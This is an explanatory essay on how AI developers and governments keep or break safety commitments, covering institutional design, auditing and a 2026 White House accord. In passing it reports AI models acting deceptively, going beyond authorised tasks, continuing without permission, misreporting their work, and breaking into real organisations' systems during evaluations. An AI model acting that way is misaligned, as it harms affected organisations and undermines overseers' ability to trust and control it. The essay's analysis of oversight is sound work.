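On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and had gone beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

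Mint credits the safety team with finding the problems. If this is right, a team with no product to sell found problems that stopped a launch within weeks of its planned date. Safety commitments also seem most likely to fail when keeping them means holding back a release. The case is good evidence that safety objections can prevail at OpenAI.

The decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that the safety team won an argument. None of the reports describes a product manager who wanted to launch the model anyway, and product managers had their own reasons to hesitate. The company meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and customers do not want an assistant that misreports what it has done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks but more likely to continue without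 permission. A company whose teams all shared the same aims could have weighed that trade-off and reached the same decision.

The circumstances also made refusal easier. Albanese had announced the Medicare breach four days earlier, and OpenAI had just paused other work with its most capable models. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers still had an advanced model. A harder test would be a model whose safety was only in doubt, at a time when there was little public scrutiny and a competitor had just moved ahead.

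The decision also covered only public release. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that reach users. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the most capable systems operate inside the companies first and that the greatest risk of losing control arises there. All the incidents described above involving OpenAI's agents took place during internal testing or training, so a rule that governs releases would not have prevented them.

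### Anthropic's pause pledge and its evaluations

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were moving ahead quickly.

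The company's leadership changed this policy openly, so anyone who had relied on the old pledge could see that it was gone. OpenAI, by contrast, never announced that it was withdrawing its promise of 20 per cent. Being open about the change left outsiders better informed but no safer. Competition was also the most foreseeable reason for wanting to break a promise to pause, so critics can fairly ask what the pledge had been worth.

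The companies' leaders then began to favour a slower pace. In July, AI company employees wrote a letter on pacing, which the companies endorsed. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for external evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Altman agreed. Leaders can endorse a letter or an essay on their own, but slowing down requires research and product teams to give up planned work.

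Anthropic can refuse to pause alone and still sincerely favour a pause that includes its rivals, like a player in the minimum-effort game who doubts the others will make the effort. But a company that only wanted to appear careful could also offer to join such a pause, and it would give up nothing as long as its rivals kept going. Anthropic did stop some work by itself in the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting its external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks.

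A different kind of organisational failure caused that halt. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The company wanted to measure how well its models could attack computers in a closed test, but it acted contrary to that aim without anyone having decided to change it.

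The most natural explanation is that staff did not know the test could reach real systems, since they would presumably have stopped it if they had. Coordination may also have failed, because when a developer and a contractor share an evaluation, each can assume that the other has checked the network. The contract can assign that check to one of them, but the developer still has to confirm that it was done, since its name is on the model.

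Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said that it would report any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner". That is a specific promise to act faster than OpenAI did in August. But the promised period starts only when Anthropic detects a case, and the July disclosure came more than three months after the first of the misconfigured tests began to go wrong. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, so a search that finds nothing may not be conclusive.

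### Google, Meta and xAI

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers without a model card. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and it later made further transparency promises at Seoul. A Google product executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the model an "experimental" release and had already tested it for safety. Google published the card about three weeks after the launch. In August sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

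Like "update" in the example of the promised thirty days of outside testing, "experimental" is a label that suits the product team and can postpone a duty that the policy team accepted. Google's staff clearly knew that the model had no card, so the problem was not a lack of information. Google seems instead to have launched models faster than it documented them, and to have resolved the conflict by reading its promise narrowly. TechCrunch also noted that Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card, and the "experimental" defence does not cover that model because it was generally available.

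In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One passage treated romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies.

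If Stone was right, the units responsible for those policies signed a document that violated them. They may have rubber-stamped it, as Aghion and Tirole's directors do with an annual report. When several people sign a 200-page document, each can assume that another has read the difficult parts. But the offending passage was in the document they signed, so they had formally been informed. Another possible explanation is that the company wanted more engaging chatbots for commercial reasons, and Stone's answer does not rule this out.

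In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed the usual review. It promised to check such changes more strictly, publish the instructions and have a team monitor Grok around the clock. On this account, an employee acted against the leaders' policy, and nobody with authority learned of the change in time to stop it.

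Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok with instructions, which was separate from the underlying model. It said the faulty code was active for 16 hours. If somebody reviewed the update and missed the danger, xAI did not break its promise to review changes. Its promise of constant monitoring is harder to reconcile with 16 hours of public posts. Either the monitoring team did not see them, or it saw them and could not quickly switch the chatbot off.

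## Arrangements that help a divided institution keep its commitments

After Grok's first failure, xAI promised stricter checks and constant monitoring, but the chatbot failed again two months later. Institutions often respond to a broken promise by adding a check, a committee or a coordinator. Each addresses some causes of failure but not others. Institutions also commonly merge units so that fewer people have to agree, but this can make matters worse because division sometimes protects a commitment.

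### Promises that no one can drop alone

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines veto players as the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change. Some are institutions, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and others are parties in a governing coalition. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) argues that policy becomes more stable as veto players multiply or their aims move further apart.

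Suppose a developer promises outside testers 30 days with each new model, and both its board and an independent safety committee must agree to any change. The board would ideally allow 10 days and the committee 40, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The committee would refuse a shorter period and the board a longer one, so the promise stays at 30 days. Any other promise between 10 and 40 days would be just as secure. If the company had started at 5 days, both would have agreed to a longer period.

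A third veto player whose ideal is 20 days adds no protection, because 20 lies between the ideals of the other two, but one whose ideal is 60 days would widen the protected range to 10 to 60 days. The number of people who must sign is therefore a poor measure of how secure a promise is, since five executives with the same interests protect it no better than one.

The arrangement also protects bad promises. If new models turn out to need 35 days of testing, the board can still hold the period at 30. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* notes that scholars tend to take for granted that more veto players make a government better able to commit itself but less able to adapt. A company can soften this trade-off by writing the adjustment into the promise. If the promise gives testers 30 days, or longer when they certify that they need it, they can run a longer test without anyone approving a policy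 change. The merits of the arrangement depend on whether the company is more likely to weaken a good promise or to need to repair a bad one.

Veto players protect a commitment from being openly overruled, but not from ignorance, inability or quiet refusal, because a veto applies only when somebody asks for a change. A product team that hands its model over three weeks late has not asked for one, so no veto player gets a chance to refuse. Veto players may even help those who refuse quietly. Tsebelis argues that courts and civil servants have more freedom where veto players disagree, because lawmakers cannot easily unite to overrule them. A team leader whose board and safety committee disagree has the same kind of freedom.

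### Central banks and the power to take back a promise

The best evidence that veto players help governments keep promises comes from monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break that promise before an election, because lower interest rates can raise employment for a while before inflation follows. Many governments have therefore let an independent central bank set interest rates. But whoever granted the bank's independence may be able to revoke it, or to replace the governor with someone more compliant.

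Philip Keefer and David Stasavage's *The Limits of Delegation* (2003) compared countries and found that an independent central bank did more for the credibility of monetary policy where there were several political veto players. Governments in those countries were also less likely to replace the central bank's governor for political reasons, and the effect was stronger where the veto players were further apart politically. A single ruling party can overturn a bank decision it dislikes, but when several parties must agree, one of them will often prefer the bank's decision to anything the others propose.

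Countries with many veto players may also have stronger courts or a freer press, so the comparison cannot prove that veto players caused the difference. Central banks are also unusually easy to monitor because statistical offices publish inflation figures every month. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how safely a company develops AI.

The finding still suggests asking who can abolish any independent safety body. Anthropic's leaders dropped the company's pledge to pause without needing outside consent. OpenAI's safety and security committee should be harder to remove, because the company negotiated its new structure with two state attorneys general. But the committee may still never use its power to halt a release.

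### The arithmetic of independent checks

Division can also help an institution catch mistakes. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Martin Landau argued that administrators were wrong to treat all duplication as waste, since engineers add spare components to make a machine more reliable than any one of its parts. Jonathan Bendor applied the argument to American public transport agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985). When several teams look for a solution, as in the Polaris programme, only one has to succeed. But reviewers who decide whether to release an AI model can approve an unsafe model or block a safe one, and a rule that reduces one kind of mistake tends to increase the other.

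Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses the danger in a dangerous model, and f the chance that a reviewer objects to a safe one. If any of n independent reviewers can stop a release, then

P(a dangerous model passes) = mⁿ

P(a safe model is blocked) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real problem and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe release. The chance that all three miss a real problem is 0.8%, and the chance that at least one objects to a safe release is about 27%. The company can require more than one objection before it stops a release.

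| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, one objection stops the release | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, two objections stop it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, only three objections stop it | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Blocking a release when at least two of three reviewers object lets through fewer dangerous models and raises fewer false alarms than relying on a single reviewer. But it lets through thirteen times as many dangerous models as blocking a release when any one of the three objects. Where a dangerous release could do irreversible harm and a mistaken refusal means a delay of a few weeks, the one-objection rule is probably worth its extra false alarms.

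A developer can usually resubmit a model, which makes a false alarm less harmful but also gives dangerous models more chances to pass. If a developer submitted the same dangerous model ten times and each review were independent, the chance of it passing at least once would rise from 0.8 per cent in one review to 7.7 per cent over all ten. Reviewers should therefore ask what the developer has changed since the last refusal.

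In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), C. F. Larry Heimann used this reasoning to argue that NASA's structure had changed in ways that made a wrongful launch more likely, while the agency was under pressure to avoid delays. An organisation that hears complaints only about delay can gradually make similar changes without anyone deciding to accept more danger.

### How shared data and shared superiors remove the gain

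The figure of 0.8 per cent depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose that they all rely on the developer's own test results, and that for one dangerous model in ten those results hide the danger completely. Let c be that chance and r the chance that a reviewer misses a danger the results do show. A dangerous model then passes with probability

c + (1 − c) · rⁿ

If each reviewer still misses 20 per cent of dangerous models overall, r is about 0.11. With three reviewers, a dangerous model passes 10.1 per cent of the time, nearly thirteen times as often as before. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because even a hundred would miss the one dangerous model in ten whose results don't show the danger. General Motors' review committee had a similar weakness, because all its members relied on the same presentation.

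A shared superior can do as much damage. Let v be the chance that the superior overrules the reviewers when they object to a dangerous model. The model then passes with probability mⁿ + (1 − mⁿ) · v. If v is 0.3, this probability is about 31 per cent, which is higher than with a single reviewer whom nobody can overrule. Three reviewers are no safer than that one reviewer once the superior overrules about one in five of their objections.

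Barkett and colleagues point out that NASA's safety engineers reported to the same management chain that was under pressure to launch. They recommend that safety staff at AI developers report through a separate chain, with authority, which the managers responsible for shipping cannot override, to delay or halt a release. They also want objections recorded, answered in writing and passed upwards by a separate route. Written answers would help an investigator see whether the company had considered its commitment, though they would not stop a determined executive from breaking it.

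Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know that others are checking. Scott Sagan described this danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argued that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. If each of three reviewers becomes careless enough to miss 60 per cent of dangerous models, 21.6 per cent of those models will pass all three, slightly more than would pass one careful reviewer.

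Independent checks are most useful against one person's error or one manager's wish to launch. They also reduce ignorance if each reviewer collects separate evidence. They help little when nobody knows how to test for a danger, because every reviewer will miss it.

### When headquarters should decide

Reviewers can stop a bad release, but they cannot make several units complete a joint task. The obvious remedy is for somebody above the units to decide for all of them. Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek ask when this is an improvement in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), the model in which managers exaggerate to headquarters. In that model, each division has a decision d to make and a local ideal θ that its manager alone knows. Division 1 loses

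(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ · (d₁ − d₂)²

where δ measures how much coordination matters, and division 2's loss has the same form.

For example, two product teams might need the same outside laboratory to test their models. One team would prefer day 0 and the other day 10, but the tests work better close together. With δ = 1, a headquarters that knew both preferences would choose days 4 and 6, for a total loss of 40. If each team knew the other's preference but cared only about its own loss, they would settle on about days 3.3 and 6.7, for a total loss of 44.4. A headquarters that knew neither preference and guessed day 5 for both would cause a loss of 50. In this example, central control does better than leaving the choice to the teams only if headquarters knows enough about their preferences.

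Headquarters relies on managers for information, and they choose what to tell it. Alonso and his colleagues conclude that centralising decisions helps when managers care mainly about their own divisions and the need to coordinate is great enough. If the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned, they should make the decisions themselves however much coordination matters, because as the need to coordinate grows, they share better information with one another and worse information with headquarters. The Pentagon and the civilian agencies wanted different things from Anthropic, so the case for a decision from above was fairly strong. It would be weaker for two safety teams that disagree only about a timetable.

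Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) examines why states start conflicts that they go on to lose, using a cross-national data set of national security institutions and case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Leaders made better judgements where agencies had regular access to them and shared information with one another, so that one agency could challenge another's claims. Leaders did worse where each agency reported separately or the leader shut the agencies out. Yet many leaders avoid the better design, because institutions that supply good information also give officials the means to punish the leader.

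Jost studied decisions about war, and leaders who want to hear disagreement may also be more careful in other ways, so the design may not explain all of the benefit. But his argument fits what reportedly happened to the White House order on AI reviews. According to Susie Wiles, David Sacks changed President Trump's mind in a last-minute call. If Sacks had had to make his case at a standing meeting in front of the treasury secretary, fewer people would have been surprised by the decision, though it might not have been a better one.

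### Lead agencies, czars and central clearance

Tony Blair's British government tried several forms of coordination after 1997 under the name "joined-up government". One of the clearest successes was the Rough Sleepers Unit, headed by Louise Casey. It had its own budget and a single target, which was to cut the number of people sleeping on England's streets by two-thirds by 2002. The official count fell from about 1,850 in 1998 to about 530 in late 2001. The size of the unit's effect is uncertain because critics alleged that officials had moved people off the streets before the counts, and there was no comparable country without such a unit.

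Most joined-up policies had no such simple measure. *Wiring It Up* (2000), a Cabinet Office report, acknowledged that working across departments had drawbacks, including less clear accountability, results that were harder to measure and the staff time spent on coordination. Christopher Pollitt's survey, *Joined-up Government* (2003), treated joined-up government as a long-term project suited to selected problems rather than to government as a whole. When several departments share a target, each can blame the others for missing it, so the reform may recreate the problem it was meant to solve.

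A czar without a budget or the power to give orders has to rely on the leader's support. As far as anyone has reported, Trump's Super Intelligence Force can only make recommendations. Curi wrote that Jay Clayton was expected to bring cohesion to its members as he does to the intelligence agencies. Congress created his post, director of national intelligence, in 2004, after inquiries found that agencies had failed to share information before the 11 September 2001 attacks. Much of the intelligence budget still goes to agencies within the Defense Department, so the comparison is only moderately encouraging.

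A lead agency has a permanent duty to bring the others together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes three working models:

- In American critical infrastructure, a designated agency for each sector convenes the owners and operators through standing channels. This prevents each party from assuming that another is in charge.
- Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within a fixed time, which reduces ignorance elsewhere.
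- The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard classification for nuclear incidents, so people in different organisations do not have to negotiate the meaning of a warning during an emergency.

Mengesha finds that AI developers' safety policies have clear internal triggers and named decision-makers but include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry where each party would file a plan for what it would do in a given scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. Some parties could forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Anyone comparing the plans could spot two parties that each expected the other to act. No one has tried the registry for AI, and companies that value their freedom of action would probably file vague plans unless a regulator could reject them.

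Central clearance happens before an official makes a promise. The White House budget office reviews American agencies' draft legislation, their testimony to Congress and their most significant regulations. It can ask other agencies whether they agree and whether they could carry out their part. This catches contradictions in the documents under review, but it adds another clearance point. It would probably not have caught the conflict over cheese in 2010, because a reviewer could have approved the dietary guidelines without seeing a pizza company's marketing contract.

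### Release vetoes, boards and internal audit

A release veto covers the last steps before a launch, where much of the risk lies for a company that promises to hold back dangerous models. It works only if its holder can refuse an exception without losing their job and receives the warning in time. It does not cover models that the company runs only internally.

A board committee can protect the person who holds the veto and make it harder for directors to say they never asked about serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The ruling gives directors of other Delaware companies a stronger reason to set up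 a reporting system for their company's most serious risks. But a committee that meets four times a year and reads only summaries can still rubber-stamp whatever managers propose.

Internal audit gives the board a source of information besides the managers it supervises. In the common "three lines model", operating managers control risks in their own work, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. The auditors report to the board, so a manager they criticise cannot simply suppress the finding. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that such auditors could find weaknesses in risk management that would otherwise go unnoticed.

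In the earlier eight-step example, the company was much more likely to keep its promise if somebody noticed when a step failed. Noticing failures is an internal auditor's job. An auditor who compared the company's public promises with its release records could have found a missing outside test before a journalist did.

Accounting research gives some support for internal audit. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, found that companies with better internal audit manipulated their reported earnings less. The reason may be that well-run companies have both good auditors and honest accounts, not that audit reduces manipulation. Accounting also has settled standards, which AI safety lacks. An internal auditor can more easily confirm that a test took place than that it measured the right thing, so the means-ends gap remains. Seven of the twelve developers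 whose frameworks SaferAI scored got zero for internal audit, so they could improve fairly cheaply.

### Who pays the outside auditor

Outside auditors have less to fear from a company's managers, but they may depend on the company for their next contract. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured the effect of this dependence in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

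For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

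The factory experiment is stronger evidence than most research on institutions because chance decided which factories had the new system. But the researchers made several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved alone. AI evaluations are also harder to check than chimney readings, which a second auditor can repeat, because two competent evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

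Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI. They want evaluators who do not need the developer's permission for access, are funded independently of the developer and can publish their own findings. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of both the aviation regulator and the industry. They recognise that more money may not quickly produce qualified independent auditors, because people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them. The best-qualified auditors therefore tend to work for the companies that need auditing or to have left them recently.

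### What the White House accord contains

Six companies have promised to adopt several of these arrangements together. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are not on the list.

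*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's four steps at length. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and ensure that the models do not break into technical systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent outsider is to assess them. An independent board committee is to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that problems are fixed.

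No law obliges the companies to do any of this. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* presents a critique by a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for national security risks. The terms of CFIUS's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The critic objects that the signatories merely "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four steps, and use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. This slightly understates what they promised, because they also state that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, although no court could enforce that promise.

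Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the accord's "self-policing" with the June order, under which the government was to examine new models before release, also on a voluntary basis. Both arrangements can operate at once, and having two examinations would help if the government's testers and a company's auditor did not both rely on the company's data.

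### From the signing to the first deadlines

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 15 October the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December officials and representatives of the six signatories agreed on the first deadlines, which *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists.

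| Step | Deadline | Cause of failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Inability, because staff get tools and procedures | Each company can set itself an easy standard |
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Ignorance of whether the controls work | The team may report to managers with launch dates |
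| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Concealment by the company's own staff | The company chooses the auditor |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Managers overruling the safety staff | The committee depends on what others report to it |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. By the CFIUS standard, the deadlines make the agreement easier to verify, since a company either has or has not hired an auditor by the end of December, but they do not make it enforceable. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. An auditor can spend that month learning how the company works, but if the standards are late, the auditor will have little to audit against.

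IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which draws on Semafor, reports that the signatories have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems. If the final definition is narrow, a team that finds a danger outside it may have no category for it, as happened to the engineer whose release form had a box only for updates.

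Administration officials argue that the accord has more force than it appears to. Curi reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and others believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law. The argument has some merit, because a company that tells investors its controls work, after an auditor has told its directors otherwise, risks a lawsuit for misleading them. The Blue Bell case suggests a similar danger under company law for directors who have no system for hearing about serious risks. But such suits usually follow a loss to shareholders, and the people an AI model harms may own no shares. Fear of a lawsuit may also lead managers to give the auditor a narrow task or keep bad news out of writing.

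In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, because her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that it is the right question. Paying auditors from a common pool and having someone other than the company assign them would be a larger improvement than setting an earlier deadline for hiring them.

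The administration is also planning a system for developers to report incidents. Stan reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build it, and that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The meeting on 15 October did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that other rules set specific deadlines: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

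OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Services Australia about the Medicare breach. A five-day limit would have been much shorter, if it had covered that case. It would not have shortened the preceding weeks, when apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach. To notice it sooner, the company needed better monitoring, which is the first of the accord's four steps. Under the accord, the monitoring results go to the company's board, and none of the four steps mentions publishing them.

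## How to judge whether an institution will act on what it says

Journalists, customers and legislators can rarely see a company's monitoring results or attend its meetings. They have to judge a promise from its text, some public records and other people's accounts, often before any deadline has passed. The following procedure starts with the wording because many promises fail at that step and need no further checking.

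1. Restate the promise as an act that an outsider could observe, with a date. "We will work with outside experts" might become "By 30 June, an outside team will have had each new model for thirty days before its release." If the wording supports no such version, nobody could ever catch the institution breaking its promise.
2. Find out who has formal authority over the act and who has real authority. The person who made the announcement often has only the former.
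3. List the units that must do something, and the units that can block the act or reverse it later.
4. Look for traces that each unit leaves independently, such as budgets, contracts, staffing, court filings, lobbying and product releases. A trace is most useful when the unit had some purpose in producing it other than to reassure the public.
5. Ask who verifies the act, who chooses and pays them, and what they may publish.
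6. Set a date to look again, and write down now what should be visible by then if the promise is on course.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk, meaning statements that a sender can make freely and the receiver cannot check, can still be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that it can convey more when the sender's interests are closer to the receiver's. A safety team has little reason to mislead a product team about a fault in a test they share, but a company that wants to avoid regulation has good reason to tell legislators that it is careful, whether or not it is.

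A costly signal is an act that is easier for a sincere sender than for an insincere one. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can learn about workers from their education because able workers acquire it more easily. Suppose that public trust brings any AI developer a benefit of 10. Letting outsiders publish what they find is a burden of 4 to a developer that follows its own safety rules, and 15 to one that breaks them and would be exposed. Only the first developer gains overall, so an observer who sees a company allow this has evidence that it follows its rules. A blog post takes almost no effort from either developer, so both will write one and an observer can't use it to tell them apart.

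The signal works because it costs the two developers different amounts. A high cost alone is not enough. If an office for outside evaluators cost each developer 4, both would pay for one, and the observer would learn nothing from it.

James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article on foreign policy. A government can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands, by acting so that backing down later would hurt it. A company that hires a testing team sinks costs, and one that signs a contract with penalties ties its hands. A public promise ties a company's hands slightly, because critics can quote it, so it deserves a little more weight than a statement the company could abandon without consequence.

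### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such evidence. The likelihood ratio for each item is the probability of seeing it if the institution is going to keep its promise, divided by the probability of seeing it if the institution is not. Multiplying the prior odds, meaning the odds before any of this evidence, by each ratio gives the new odds that the institution will keep its promise.

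Suppose that an observer starts at 1:1, or even odds, and finds three things:

| Evidence | If the promise will be kept | If it will not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement | 96% | 80% | 1.2 |
| A funded team | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A contrary act by a unit whose help is required | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

posterior odds = 1 × 1.2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.9

Odds of 0.9 to 1 are a probability of 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent. The contrary act more than cancels out the funded team, and the statement hardly matters. These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. A ratio of 0.1 for the contrary act would lower the probability to 26 per cent, while a ratio of 5 for the funded team would instead raise it to 60 per cent. The calculation is most useful for showing which item the conclusion depends on.

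If five officials make the same statement, an observer who counts each one separately multiplies five likelihood ratios of 1.2 and gets about 2.5. This raises the odds that the promise will be kept to 1.87, a probability of 65 per cent. But if a central office wrote the line and every official repeats it when asked, the later officials would have said it whether or not the promise was sound. The likelihood ratio for each repetition is therefore close to 1, and the five statements have a combined ratio of about 1.2. When White House staff said in the autumn of 2026 that they were "one team" and that there was "no daylight" between them, each additional speaker added very little evidence.

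Officials repeating a commitment is some evidence that the institution means it, if they are free to refuse. The evidence is stronger when the speaker's unit stands to lose from the commitment. A head of safety would welcome a promise to delay unsafe launches in almost any circumstances, so hearing it from her adds little. A head of sales, whose bonus depends on launch dates, might publicly confirm the promise in 30 per cent of cases where the company means it and 10 per cent where it does not. Her confirmation is then three times as likely if the company means it, the same ratio as for the funded team.

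### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, Sam Altman replied that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same".

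Altman's sentence included no date, no number of evaluators and no description of their work beyond their access. Both companies later addressed publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, records that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

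Restated, the promise is that by the end of 2026, people the company does not employ will be able to see roughly what its own risk staff see, with no end date for that access. They will check whether the company keeps its own rules, and they will decide what to publish. Neither company named that date, but it is a fair choice because Amodei said he was committing Anthropic "now" and Altman promised more news "soon".

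Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. It gave six employees of METR, the evaluation group, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. The main sources for OpenAI's terms are Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes them at length, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

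| Part of the promise | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access like an employee's | Close to that of the company's own risk staff, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each assessor, and no access to Slack, where staff message one another |
| No fixed end | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
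| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, but can ask for others |
| Checking whether the company keeps its rules | METR may publish on the company's practices | None of the four assessments covers this, by Zvi's reading |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI redacts confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |

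Anthropic's terms are much closer to the promise, but they apply only to METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of the company's three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If Anthropic later describes SecureBio's work as embedded evaluation, the term will mean much less than it does for METR.

### Who had to carry out the pledges

Amodei and Altman had the formal authority to open their companies to outsiders, but in practice it soon passed to whoever drafted the contracts. Lawyers had to agree on publication, security staff had to issue accounts, researchers had to explain their training methods, and managers had to let people talk. Any of them could limit the outsiders' access without opposing the promise to grant it.

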